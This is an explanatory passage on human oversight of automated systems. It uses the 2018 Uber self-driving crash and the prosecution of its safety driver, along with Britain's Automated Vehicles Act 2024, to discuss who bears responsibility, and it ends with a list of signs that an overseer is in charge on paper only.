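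A later legal case shows the strength and limits of this idea. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The company had recently reduced its test crews from two people to one.

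The driver could have put the phone down, and excusing every inattentive supervisor would remove a reason to pay attention. Elish's objection applies to the fact that only the person with the least influence over the design faced a criminal penalty. Lawmakers can divide responsibility differently. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on, and makes a company answerable instead. The protection does not cover Level 2 systems.

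These are signs that an organisation has a person in charge on paper only:

- Nobody can say what share of planted errors the overseer catches, or nobody has ever planted any.
- The overseer has the authority to reject a decision but has to explain each rejection to a manager, while approvals need no explanation.
- The daily number of cases leaves less time for each than it takes to read the evidence.
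- After a failure, the investigation covers what the overseer did and leaves out what the system showed them.
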